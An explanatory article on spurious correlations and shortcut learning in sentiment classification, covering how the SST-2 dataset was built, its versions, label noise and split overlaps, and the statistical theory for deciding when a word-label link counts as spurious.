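# Spurious correlations in text classification and the SST-2 sentiment dataset

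## Sentiment classification, spurious correlations and shortcuts

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. One of the most widely used datasets for the task is SST-2, a set of English film-review sentences and phrases, each labelled "positive" or "negative". It derives from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), published in 2013.

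By 2018 the best computer programs gave the right label on SST-2 more than 93% of the time. That figure doesn't show how they chose the labels. Positive and negative reviews tend to name different directors, actors and genres, and a program can learn from any difference that helps it guess the label. Researchers call a misleading link between such a detail and the label a spurious correlation, and a program's reliance on it a shortcut.

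### How a text classifier works

A text classifier is a function that takes a text and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. One of the simplest kinds, bag-of-words logistic regression, ignores word order. It learns a number, called a coefficient, for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the coefficients of the words in a text to get a total $s$, and converts the total into a probability of the positive label, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. It predicts "positive" when $s$ is above zero.

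A simple classifier's mistakes can be traced to the coefficients it gives individual words. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that labelled "Really good movie" negative because the negative coefficient for "movie" (−0.236) outweighed the positive one for "good" (0.231).

Much of the research on shortcuts in text concerns a more capable kind of classifier, for which BERT is the usual example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described a neural network that learns in two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels. The network processes about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia with 15% of the word pieces hidden, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the hidden pieces well from the words on both sides. (A second exercise, judging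 whether one sentence follows another, runs alongside.)

The second stage, fine-tuning, turns this general network into a classifier. Devlin and colleagues place a special marker in front of every text, and the network computes for that marker a vector $C$, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT, which stands for the whole text. One new layer, a matrix $W$ with a row for each label, converts the vector into label probabilities, $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$. With two labels the new layer holds 1,536 numbers, against 110 million already in the network. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, old and new, to make the average loss over $N$ labelled examples as small as possible:

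$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a text, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), or more plainly, standard training. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with three passes over the phrase-level version of SST-2, which has about 67,000 training items, including fragments as well as whole sentences. The smaller BERT reached 93.5% accuracy on the test set and the larger one 94.9%.

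Those results are from 2018, but the design is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it, and Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, fine-tuned BERT and the closely related RoBERTa to study shortcuts.

The formula above depends only on predictions and labels, so a network that classifies a review correctly because of the word "wonderful" can have exactly the same loss as one that does so because of the director's name. The training task specifies the correct answers but not how to reach them, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives as the first reason models learn shortcuts.

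### The Spielberg example

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a bag-of-words classifier to 10,662 film-review sentences, the collection from which SST derives, and examined the words with large coefficients. The positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", as expected, but also "animated" and "spielberg". The negative words included "boring" and "failure", but "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a larger coefficient than "failure".

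Many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews, so his name occurs mostly in positive reviews, but the name does not make a review positive. To check this, Wang and Culotta looked for near-identical contexts with a different word in the same place and compared their labels. The closest match for "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" was "it works under the direction of kevin", and both were positive. The phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", which came from a negative sentence, so replacing "refreshing" changed the label.

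A spurious correlation is a link in the data between a feature and the label that does not follow from the definition of the task. It exists whether or not anyone trains a model on the data. A shortcut is a trained model's use of such a link.

Spurious correlations can have systematic causes. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes correlations that come from the world from those that come from how the data was collected. The Spielberg link seems to be the first kind, since he has made many well-liked films, and more reviews gathered in the same way would probably contain it too. Taking all the positive reviews from one website and all the negative ones from another would create the second kind, because each site's formatting would then correlate with one label.

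Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out the general idea of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They brought together failures that different fields had studied under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reacting to the questioner's face). Most of their examples come from image recognition, but one from text is a BERT model that beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not".

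Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. This definition makes failure part of what a shortcut is, which is awkward for anyone asking whether a shortcut does harm. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) do the same in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, where they define shortcuts as spurious correlations that models learn and that work well on standard benchmarks but poorly in more complex tests. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses the term whenever a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, whether or not the model fails under harder conditions.

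Researchers have not settled on how to use the terms "spurious correlation" and "shortcut". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use them interchangeably in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, while *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still tries to bring the separate vocabularies together. Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation spurious.

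### Why an ordinary test set misses the shortcut

Researchers normally divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the development set for choices such as the learning rate (how much each update changes the model), and keep the test set for the final score. If they draw all three parts at random from one pool, the parts share whatever correlations the pool contains.

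Suppose a pool of 20,000 reviews has 200 that mention Spielberg, and 180 of those are positive. A test set of 2,000 reviews drawn at random from the pool would have about 20 that mention him, about 18 of them positive. The rule "Spielberg means positive" would be right on about 18 of those 20, which is roughly the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT on SST-2. Its two mistakes would lower overall accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

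Geirhos and colleagues showed the same thing with a toy image task. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the locations. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on pictures with that layout could distinguish these rules.

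An ordinary test set can even favour a classifier that uses shortcuts. Wang and Culotta divided their test sentences into a majority group, where the spurious words point to the right label, and a minority group, where they mislead, such as negative sentences containing "spielberg". They then deleted spurious words from the classifier's vocabulary step by step. AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive sentence above a random negative one, rose by up to 20% in the minority group and fell by about 20% in the majority group. The majority group was larger, so the combined score fell, and anyone choosing a classifier by that score would have kept the one with the shortcuts.

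### Correlation, use and error

Three claims about Spielberg's name are easily confused: it correlates with the positive label in the data, a given model uses it to make predictions, and this use causes errors on new reviews. Counting labels is enough to establish the correlation. Showing that the model uses the name requires examining the model, and showing that this causes errors requires new reviews with known labels.

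A word can correlate with a label without a model relying on it, because other words in the review may also predict the label. If most of the positive reviews that mention Spielberg also contain "masterpiece" or "enjoyable", a model can fit those reviews without using the name.

Much of the early evidence on shortcuts in text, including the clearest demonstrations, comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In NLI data, negation words tend to go with the label "contradicts", and heavy word overlap between the two sentences with "follows".

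Ravuru and Srivastava found that in MNLI, a large natural language inference dataset, the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent. They point out that this odds ratio alone does not show whether a BERT model relies on the word. To test for reliance, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove a cue while keeping the correct answer the same, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue fell.

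BERT used nine of ten cues that correlated with a label in MNLI, and RoBERTa used six, although both had learned from the same data. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10.01, far above that of "never".

They ran the same check on SST-2 and found that the model used none of the five testable cues. But they tested only one BERT model with one random seed, and they describe the cues as sentiment words, so the result has little bearing on names like Spielberg.

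*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined how a fine-tuned model represents words and found "Spielberg" close to words that actually express praise. Unlike label counts, this finding describes the model itself, but it doesn't show that changing the name would change a prediction.

A classifier can use the name "Spielberg" without making an error. In the majority group, the name pushes the prediction toward the correct label, and in a review that calls a Spielberg film boring and a failure, the other words may outweigh it. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the standard example of harm. A reviewer writes that "Spielberg is a great spinner of a yarn" but that this time the film didn't work, and the classifier predicts "positive".

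The example is a good illustration but weak proof that the name caused the error. The sentence also contains "great", and a classifier that handles "however" badly would make the same mistake about any director. A counterfactual edit could test this by replacing "Spielberg" with a director who has no such record, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the prediction turns negative. Even a successful edit would show only that the error can happen, not how often it does.

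### New sources and reversed correlations

Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are test data that come from a different source than the training data or contain different correlations, and these two kinds of data test different things.

Wang and Culotta give a simple example of a changed correlation, in which Spielberg makes a bad film. Suppose 18 of 20 reviews that mentioned him were positive before, and 18 of 20 are negative now, though the new reviews use the same general vocabulary. A model that predicts sentiment from his name alone would drop from 18 correct predictions to 2.

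Testing a model on reviews from a different source may not test the shortcut, even though the change looks more drastic. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared SST-2 with other datasets, including Amazon reviews of kitchen goods, and ranked words by how much attention the network gave them. "Terrific" and "exhilarating" ranked near the top for SST-2, and "thermometer" and "Cuisinart" for the kitchen reviews. Because kitchen reviews don't mention Spielberg, a model with a strong Spielberg shortcut could do well on them, while a model without one could do badly because much of the vocabulary is new to it.

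Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, made the distinction precise. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, with frequency $p(z)$ in training and $q(z)$ in testing. If the feature occurs in only one of the two, it contributes to what they call diversity shift. If it occurs in both but its link to the label $y$ differs, it contributes to correlation shift, which they measure as

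$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz$$

taken over the features that occur in both. Their standard example of a reversal is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the colour goes with one label in training and with the other in testing. The link need not flip completely: *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes correlation shift as covering correlations that are "altered or reversed".

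The Spielberg case is also small by this formula. The name occurs in 1% of reviews before and after the bad film, and the share of those reviews labeled positive falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Its contribution is ½ × 0.01 × 1.6 = 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall accuracy on 2,000 reviews would fall by less than a percentage point even though the model now gets nearly every Spielberg review wrong, which is a reason to score the affected reviews separately.

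Outside such constructed cases, the two kinds of shift often occur together. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical classifier that learns to detect a diagnosis from the patient records of several hospitals. Some hospitals see the condition more often, and each formats its records differently, so the formatting predicts the diagnosis. Accuracy drops at a hospital outside the training data. The new records may contain unfamiliar phrasing, or familiar formatting that no longer predicts the same diagnosis, and the drop alone does not show which caused the errors. Finding out would require comparing the classifier's predictions on the same record in different hospitals' formats, with the diagnosis unchanged.

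## How the SST-2 dataset was collected and labelled

The text in SST-2 comes from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that quotes short excerpts from film reviews and marks each review "fresh" or "rotten". In 2005, Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published 10,662 of these excerpts, half from fresh reviews and half from rotten ones, for testing sentiment classifiers. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, broke the excerpts into phrases and paid people to give every phrase a new label. SST-2 is the part of the resulting Stanford Sentiment Treebank that isn't labelled neutral.

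### From review excerpts to parse trees

Pang and Lee took their labels from the reviewer's overall verdict, so they labelled every excerpt from a "fresh" review positive, whatever it contained. For example, in the supplement to their paper, Socher and colleagues quote "Ultimately feels empty and unsatisfying, like swallowing a Communion wafer without the wine", which was labelled positive because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. Because the excerpt contains no praise, a classifier must either fit the label using other words or get the excerpt wrong.

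Wang and Culotta's classifier learned from these older labels, so "spielberg" and "seagal" may have somewhat different links to the labels in SST-2.

Socher and colleagues used the original web pages to restore the capital letters, which their parser needed and Pang and Lee's release had dropped. They removed leftover HTML and 57 foreign-language excerpts, which left 10,605. The Stanford Parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, then split about 1,100 excerpts into two or more sentences, for a total of 11,855 sentences.

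The parser represents each sentence as a binary tree. Each leaf is a token (a word or punctuation mark), and every other node joins two smaller phrases into a larger one. A sentence of $n$ tokens therefore has $2n-1$ nodes. The average sentence in SST-2 has about 20 tokens, which gives 39 nodes. At that rate, the treebank contains over 400,000 nodes. Many of them repeat, because words like "the" occur in many sentences, and the number of distinct phrases is 215,154.

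### Three judges and a slider

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, provided the new labels. Each task contained ten phrases drawn at random from the whole set, and three workers rated each phrase. Socher and colleagues mixed the phrases so that the words following a phrase in its sentence couldn't influence its rating. Their sample task includes "its utter sincerity", "investigate", "50s" and "Ivory productions", and a worker couldn't tell which sentences these came from.

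Workers rated phrases on a slider with 25 positions. Seven had names, from "very negative" to "very positive", with three unnamed positions between each pair of neighbours. The slider started at neutral, and workers had to click on it even to leave it there. The instructions gave "the newspaper" and "We" as examples of neutral phrases, and warned that the task was highly subjective and generally had no right answer.

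Most workers put the slider on one of the five middle names and rarely used the extremes, so Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five classes. The data release stores one score from 0 to 1 for each distinct phrase. FinClip's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank V1.0数据集* (2022), a repost of the release notes, gives the cut-offs:

| Score | Class |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | very negative |
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | negative |
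| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | neutral |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | positive |
| above 0.8, up to 1 | very positive |

With only three workers rating each phrase, one person can decide its class. Suppose the 25 positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with neutral at 0.5 and "positive" at 0.83. If two workers choose neutral and the third chooses "positive", the average is 0.61 and the phrase counts as positive. This could explain why a fragment like "in world cinema" has a positive label in SST-2. The individual ratings would show whether it does, and they can be downloaded from the treebank's website, Stanford NLP's *Deeply Moving*.

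Because the dataset stores one score per distinct phrase, a word also has the same label in every sentence. For example, "sharply" is labelled positive whether the sentence calls a script sharply written or says that a film goes sharply downhill.

### Removing the neutral class

Researchers reduce the five classes to two by merging the two negative classes, merging the two positive ones and discarding the neutral items. *Supervised sentiment analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Potts, one of the treebank's designers, gives the counts for complete sentences. Of 8,544 training sentences, 3,310 are negative, 3,610 positive and 1,624 neutral. Removing the neutral ones leaves 6,920, a 19% reduction. The development set shrinks from 1,101 sentences to 872, and the test set from 2,210 to 1,821.

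The loss is much larger among fragments, because most short phrases are neutral. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a newer sentiment benchmark, reports that SST's phrase-level training set has 159,274 items, of which 81,658 are neutral. Removing them discards just over half of the labels.

### Several training sets with one name

Researchers use the name SST-2 for training sets that differ in size by a factor of ten.

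| Version | Training items | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level SST-2 | 6,920 | complete sentences |
| GLUE's SST-2 | 67,349 | mostly fragments |
| OpenAI's count | 76,961 | sentences and fragments |

Most people download the middle version, which is part of GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks that became a standard test for models like BERT. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) write that they "use only sentence-level labels" for SST-2, but they list 67,000 training items, more than five times the number of sentences in the treebank. *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2*, the dataset's description on Hugging Face, where many researchers get the data, also calls each item a "complete sentence".

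The data contradicts both descriptions. At most 6,920 of the 67,349 items can be complete training sentences, so roughly nine in ten are fragments. Of the first 100 rows shown on Hugging Face, only twelve end in a full stop, and four are single words: "heroes", "sharply", "disappointments" and "generates". GLUE's training items average about ten tokens, compared with 20.32 for the complete sentences, according to IEEE DataPort's *movie reviews;Stanford Sentiment Treebank*.

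Most items in GLUE's training set are fragments, but the development and test sets contain only complete sentences. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) reports that 55.8% of the items in GLUE's training set are positive, compared with 50.9% in its development set.

OpenAI's figure of 76,961 comes from a project on learning sentiment from unlabelled reviews. The gap of nearly 10,000 items between this count and GLUE's may come from different handling of duplicates. For its own results, the project ignored the phrase labels and used the 6,920 sentences. Hugging Face warns against comparing scores on this version with scores on GLUE's. A sentence-level version also circulates, and according to the description at Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank*, its training data is not on the phrase level. A statement that a model "was trained on SST-2" therefore doesn't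 identify which of these sets was used.

### One sentence as training rows

The supplement to the 2013 paper includes the labelled tree for "Dark and disturbing, but also surprisingly funny." It has nine tokens, counting the comma and the full stop, and therefore 17 nodes. The judges' ratings put ten of them in the neutral class. The other seven would give these rows in a phrase-level version of SST-2:

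| Training row | Label |
|---|---|
| dark and disturbing , but also surprisingly funny . | positive |
| dark and disturbing , but also surprisingly funny | positive |
| also surprisingly funny | positive |
| surprisingly funny | positive |
| surprisingly | positive |
| funny | positive |
| disturbing | negative |

The first two rows differ only by a full stop. Five of the seven rows contain "funny", and all five are labelled positive, which is reasonable because "funny" is praise.

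The word "dark" is more of a problem. On its own it was neutral, as was the phrase "dark and disturbing", so neither is in the table. The two rows that do contain "dark" are both positive, as are all three rows that contain "also". The version with a neutral class would include "dark" and "also" as neutral rows, which would teach a model that neither word indicates sentiment. Removing the neutral rows removes that evidence and leaves the rows in which the words happen to appear in praise. Other sentences will add negative rows containing "dark", so the link may cancel out over the whole dataset, but a rare word such as an actor's surname may not appear in any other sentence.

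### How this structure could lead to shortcuts

Some of GLUE's training rows contain little more than a name. The rows "it 's robert duvall !" and "so much like a young robert deniro" are both labelled positive. The judges may have read the exclamation mark as enthusiasm, or they may have liked the actors. A model has only five tokens from which to predict the first row's label, and two of them are the actor's name.

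For the bag-of-words classifier described earlier, the size of the effect can be worked out. When training processes a positive text to which the classifier gives probability $p$, it raises the coefficient of each word in the text by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1-p)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Take a complete sentence with plenty of praise and a total of $s=3$. The classifier already gives it a probability of 0.95, so an actor's name in that sentence gains only $0.05\,\eta$. A fragment with no familiar sentiment words has a total near 0 and a probability near 0.5, and there the name gains $0.5\,\eta$, ten times as much. BERT's updates don't follow such a simple rule, so for BERT this is an argument by analogy.

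GLUE's training set repeats text because it includes phrases nested inside longer ones. For example, the row "the part where nothing 's happening ," also appears within a longer row that begins "which half of dragonfly is worse". Both are labelled negative. Standard training averages the loss over rows, so an opinion that appears in five nested fragments has five times the weight of one that appears only as a whole sentence. The repetition also makes label counts look better supported than they are. If a surname occurs in six positive rows, they may all come from one sentence by one reviewer, and a statistical test that treats them as six independent observations will overstate the link between the surname and positive labels.

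A fragment's label can also come from its subject matter. One positive sentence in the Hugging Face copy of the dataset recommends a film for the actress Karen Black and her over-the-top performance as a character called Dirty Dick. The fragment "as a fringe feminist conspiracy theorist", which describes that character, is a separate row with a negative label. A judge who saw only those six words could hardly know that the reviewer enjoyed the character, and probably rated how unpleasant such a person sounded. Training on this row teaches a model to associate "feminist" and "conspiracy" with bad reviews.

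Because SST-2 has no neutral class, a classifier trained on it has to call every text positive or negative, even a cast list or a plot summary, and some feature of the text has to decide which. Potts, Geiger and colleagues chose three classes for DynaSent to avoid "the false presupposition that all texts convey binary sentiment".

All the text is film criticism. "Shot on ugly digital video" is labelled negative and "spiffy animated feature" positive. Both labels are sensible, but they also link a recording format to negative sentiment and a genre to positive sentiment. *Supervised sentiment*, a copy of a course notebook on the treebank hosted on notebook.community, says the dataset avoids many hard cases because it contains only focused, evaluative writing. One of its examples is "There was an earthquake in LA", where the sentiment depends on who is speaking and to whom.

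The rows, the repetition and the absence of neutral text are documented, but it is an inference that they make BERT-like models rely more on names and topics. Wang and Culotta found the Spielberg correlation in a collection without fragments, so fragments aren't necessary for such a correlation. A direct test would be to train the same model once on the 6,920 sentences and once on the 67,349 items, swap names in new reviews, and compare how often each version's prediction changes.

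### The designers' case for phrase labels

Socher and colleagues wanted phrase labels because classifiers relied too much on single words. A system that adds up positive and negative words will classify a review as positive if it contains "funny" and "witty". Stanford NLP gives the counterexample "This movie was actually neither that funny, nor super witty." If only the whole sentence is labelled, a model has to infer which word reversed the meaning. Labels at every node mark "funny" as positive and the phrase with "neither" as negative, which shows where the reversal happens.

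They built a network to use this information, the recursive neural tensor network (RNTN). It represents each word as a vector and computes the vector for a phrase from the vectors $b$ and $c$ of its two parts:

$$p = f\left(\begin{bmatrix} b\\ c\end{bmatrix}^{T} V \begin{bmatrix} b\\ c\end{bmatrix} + W\begin{bmatrix} b\\ c\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

Training adjusts the numbers in $W$ and $V$, and $f$ maps each result into the range from −1 to 1. The term with $V$ multiplies the two parts, which lets a word like "not" change the effect of its neighbour instead of only adding to it. The network repeats this step up the tree, predicts a label at every node, and learns from the errors at all of them.

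The phrase labels helped a good deal. Trained on sentence labels alone, the RNTN reached 79.8% on positive and negative test sentences, and with labels at all nodes it reached 85.4%. Two simpler tree networks improved as well, from 78.2% to 82.4% and from 80.0% to 82.9%. (The designers also ran small tests on negation and on sentences with "but".)

Phrase labels might even weaken a shortcut based on names. If "masterpiece" is a separate training example labelled positive, a model can learn to associate that word with the label, and the director's name is then less useful for predicting the label of a sentence that contains both. Like the opposing arguments, this is an inference.

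But the 2013 result came from networks that started with random word vectors and had the trees as part of their input. GLUE's version is a flat list of rows, which doesn't mark "disturbing" and "dark and disturbing , but also surprisingly funny ." as parts of the same sentence. It also leaves out the neutral rows, so several of the intermediate phrases between those two are missing. BERT has less need of the extra labels anyway, because it has already learned a lot about words in pretraining. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, fine-tuned the larger BERT on 500 items and got 88.1% on the test set, more than the RNTN scored after training on the whole treebank.

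### Disagreement and wrong labels

The three judges often differed. Socher and colleagues report an average variance of 9.72 on the 25-point scale, a spread of about three positions. Neighbouring names on the slider, such as "somewhat positive" and "positive", are four positions apart, so the judges typically differed by a little less than one such step. A difference of that size rarely matters for a rave review, but it can easily move a lukewarm phrase into or out of the neutral class.

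Potts, Geiger and colleagues checked the sentence-level labels in the SST development set by having five new workers label every sentence. The workers could choose positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed, and a label needed at least three of the five votes to be assigned.

| New label | Originally positive | Originally negative | Originally neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 2 | 64 |
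| Negative | 5 | 359 | 57 |
| No sentiment | 23 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixed | 34 | 35 | 39 |
| No majority | 15 | 24 | 25 |

The new workers confirmed 726 of the 872 labels in SST-2's development set (83%) and reversed 7 (0.8%). The other 139 sentences were judged mixed or without sentiment, or had no majority label. A model that gets one of these 139 wrong may have chosen a label that some readers would also choose, so it would be a mistake to count such errors as evidence of a shortcut.

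Agreement was much lower for the neutral class. The new workers agreed with only 44 of its 229 labels and found a clear positive or negative opinion in 121 of the sentences. Averaging the ratings is probably part of the reason. If one judge reacts to the praise in a sentence and another to the complaint, their ratings cancel out and the sentence looks neutral. Removing the neutral class therefore removed many sentences that express an opinion, presumably the hedged and mixed ones, which makes SST-2 easier to classify than film reviews in general.

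Workers in the two rounds of labelling answered slightly different questions. The new workers judged the author's sentiment and had a "mixed" option, so a changed label doesn't always mean the first one was wrong. The check covered only sentences. The fragments that make up most of GLUE's training set had less context and also three judges each, so their labels are probably noisier, though how much noisier is unknown.

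### Overlap between the splits

The release assigns each sentence to the training, development or test set. About 1,100 excerpts had already been split into several sentences, so parts of one reviewer's remark can end up in different sets, as can two reviews of the same film. These overlaps don't put identical text in both the training and test sets, but they can put the same actor and the same opinion in both. A shortcut based on the actor's name would then still work on the test set.

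A fragment of a training sentence can also exactly match a very short test sentence. How often any of this happens in SST-2 isn't established. The release notes give no count, and Hugging Face's description has only the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" under its headings for biases and other known limitations. An older film-review dataset gives reason for concern. Potts, Geiger and colleagues mention problems with the split in Pang and Lee's 2004 dataset of 2,000 full reviews that make the task artificially easy.

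### Scores from 2013 to 2026

Before the treebank, the best programs had below 80% accuracy at classifying review sentences as positive or negative. The RNTN set a record of 85.4% in 2013, a few points above models that only counted words and word pairs. The larger BERT model reached 94.9% in 2018, and by May 2019 a BERT variant that Nangia and Bowman call BigBird had reached 95.6%.

Nangia and Bowman also measured human accuracy by having crowdworkers practise on 20 examples and then label 500 random sentences from the test set, with five workers per sentence. The majority vote matched the official label 97.8% of the time. With only 500 sentences, the margin of error is a little over one percentage point.

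When all five workers agreed on a sentence, their label always matched the official one, yet BERT still got 2.5% of these sentences wrong. This is the study's most useful result for research on shortcuts. These labels are about as reliable as labels get, so ambiguity and bad labels can't explain the errors. A shortcut might explain some of them, and so might a failure to process a complicated sentence correctly.

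Wizwand's undated *sst 2* page, which collects results from papers, lists a best test accuracy of 98% in one table and 97.1% in another. If the higher figure is right, the best model makes about 36 mistakes on the 1,821 test sentences and matches the human baseline.

Researchers still use the dataset, though often in reduced form. *LiME* (2026) uses 5,000 training items and tests on the 872 development sentences. *EmbBERT* (2025) also tests on the development set, explaining that GLUE doesn't publish its test labels. (The original treebank does include labels for its test sentences, so they may be in a language model's training data.) Each of the 872 sentences counts for 0.11 percentage points of accuracy, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% can score from about 93.5% to 96.5% by chance, a range wider than many of the differences between recent models.

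## Theory: when a link between a word and a label is spurious

The name "Spielberg" and the word "terrific" both occur mostly in positive reviews. Most people wouldn't call the link between "terrific" and the positive label spurious, because the word expresses praise. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that both links are spurious. Other researchers disagree, and the dispute affects practical choices, such as whether to rebalance a training set or teach a model to ignore a word.

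Statisticians usually call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from coincidence or a third factor that influences both. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that machine-learning researchers often judge correlations by practical criteria, such as whether they hurt a model's performance or conflict with a social goal. By these looser criteria, the link between "terrific" and the positive label could count as spurious in one project but not in another.

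### Competency problems

A competent reader doesn't decide that a review is positive on seeing the word "amazing", because it might follow "not" or be sarcastic. Gardner and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. They represent a text as a list of zeros and ones, where $x_i = 1$ means that word $i$ occurs. A task with two labels is a competency problem if no single word gives any information about the label:

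$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5 \quad \text{for every } i$$

"Terrific" would then have to occur as often in negative texts as in positive ones, and any difference would count as spurious. Only combinations of words could carry information about the label.

Whether a link between a word and a label is spurious depends on what the classifier is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, and that a system built only to sort film reviews should exploit this. They object to using the word as a cue when a researcher wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. A classifier that scored well on SST-2 by counting words would be useful for sorting reviews, but its score would be poor evidence that it understands them.

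The assumption suits natural language inference better than sentiment. A reader can't tell from the word "cat" in a pair of sentences whether one follows from the other. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) adopt the assumption only for natural language inference and for spotting duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial.

SST-2 fits the assumption even less well because some rows in GLUE's version contain only one word. In those rows, no context can change the word's meaning, so the word alone has to determine the label.

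### The z-statistic

Even in a perfectly unbiased dataset, few words would split exactly evenly. Gardner and colleagues therefore need a test for whether a word's split is too uneven to be chance. Suppose $n$ texts contain the word, and each is positive with probability $p_0$, independently of the others. The number of positive texts then has mean $np_0$ and variance $np_0(1-p_0)$, so the positive share has mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}$. The z-statistic is the distance of the observed share $\hat p$ from $p_0$, in standard deviations:

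$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

If a word occurs in 200 texts and 140 of them are positive, the observed positive share is 0.7, the expected share is 0.5, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25/200} \approx 0.035$. This gives $z \approx 5.7$, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries.

A test of every word in a vocabulary needs a strict threshold, because some of the thousands of words will look uneven by luck. Gardner and colleagues divide a significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, 28,000 in the inference dataset they examined, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of about 5. The share a word needs to reach it falls quickly as the word becomes more common:

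| Texts containing the word | Positive share needed for z = 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 85.4% |
| 200 | 67.7% |
| 2,000 | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 51.8% |

Earlier studies mostly used pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset ranks words only by the share of their occurrences that have a given label. It therefore puts words that occur only once at the top of the list and misses common words that lean slightly toward one label.

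Both $p_0$ and $n$ need care when the test is applied to SST-2. Using GLUE's overall positive share of 55.8% as $p_0$ lowers the example's $z$ from 5.7 to 4.0, below the threshold. Nested fragments matter more because they aren't independent observations. If the 200 rows came from only 40 sentences, and rows from the same sentence always shared a label, $z$ would be about 2.5 even with $p_0 = 0.5$.

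### Biased collection and larger datasets

Gardner and colleagues explain uneven splits with a simple model of how people create data. A person draws a text from an ideal, balanced source. If the text contains word $i$ and has a negative label, the person throws it away with probability $r_i$ and draws again. Half of the drawn texts with the word are positive and all of them survive, while a fraction $1-r_i$ of the negative half survives. The positive share among the survivors is

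$$p(y=1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-r_i)/2} = \frac{1}{2-r_i}$$

For "terrific" to reach 70%, $r_i$ has to be about 0.57. If 50 positive and 50 negative texts contain the word, the person keeps all the positive ones and about 21 of the negative ones, so 50 of the 71 remaining texts, or about 70%, are positive.

Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share at $1/(2-r_i)$ but shrinks the standard deviation, so $z$ grows with the square root of $n$ and even a tiny bias eventually becomes detectable. If people discard only 4% of the negative texts with some word, its positive share is 51%, and the word passes the threshold after about 60,000 occurrences. Hiring more annotators helps if their habits differ, since the biases then partly cancel, but almost everyone uses "terrific" as praise.

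The model is a strained description of SST-2. Critics wrote "terrific" when they liked a film, and nobody discarded negative reviews containing the word. The model assumes a balanced source, in which critics write "not terrific" or use the word sarcastically as often as they mean it, but no such source has ever existed. Gardner and colleagues say that rejection sampling approximates the outcome of human bias and isn't meant to describe how people think. That is reasonable for an annotator who was asked to invent a contradiction and used "nobody", but when film critics use "terrific" in positive reviews, the "bias" is mostly the word's ordinary meaning.

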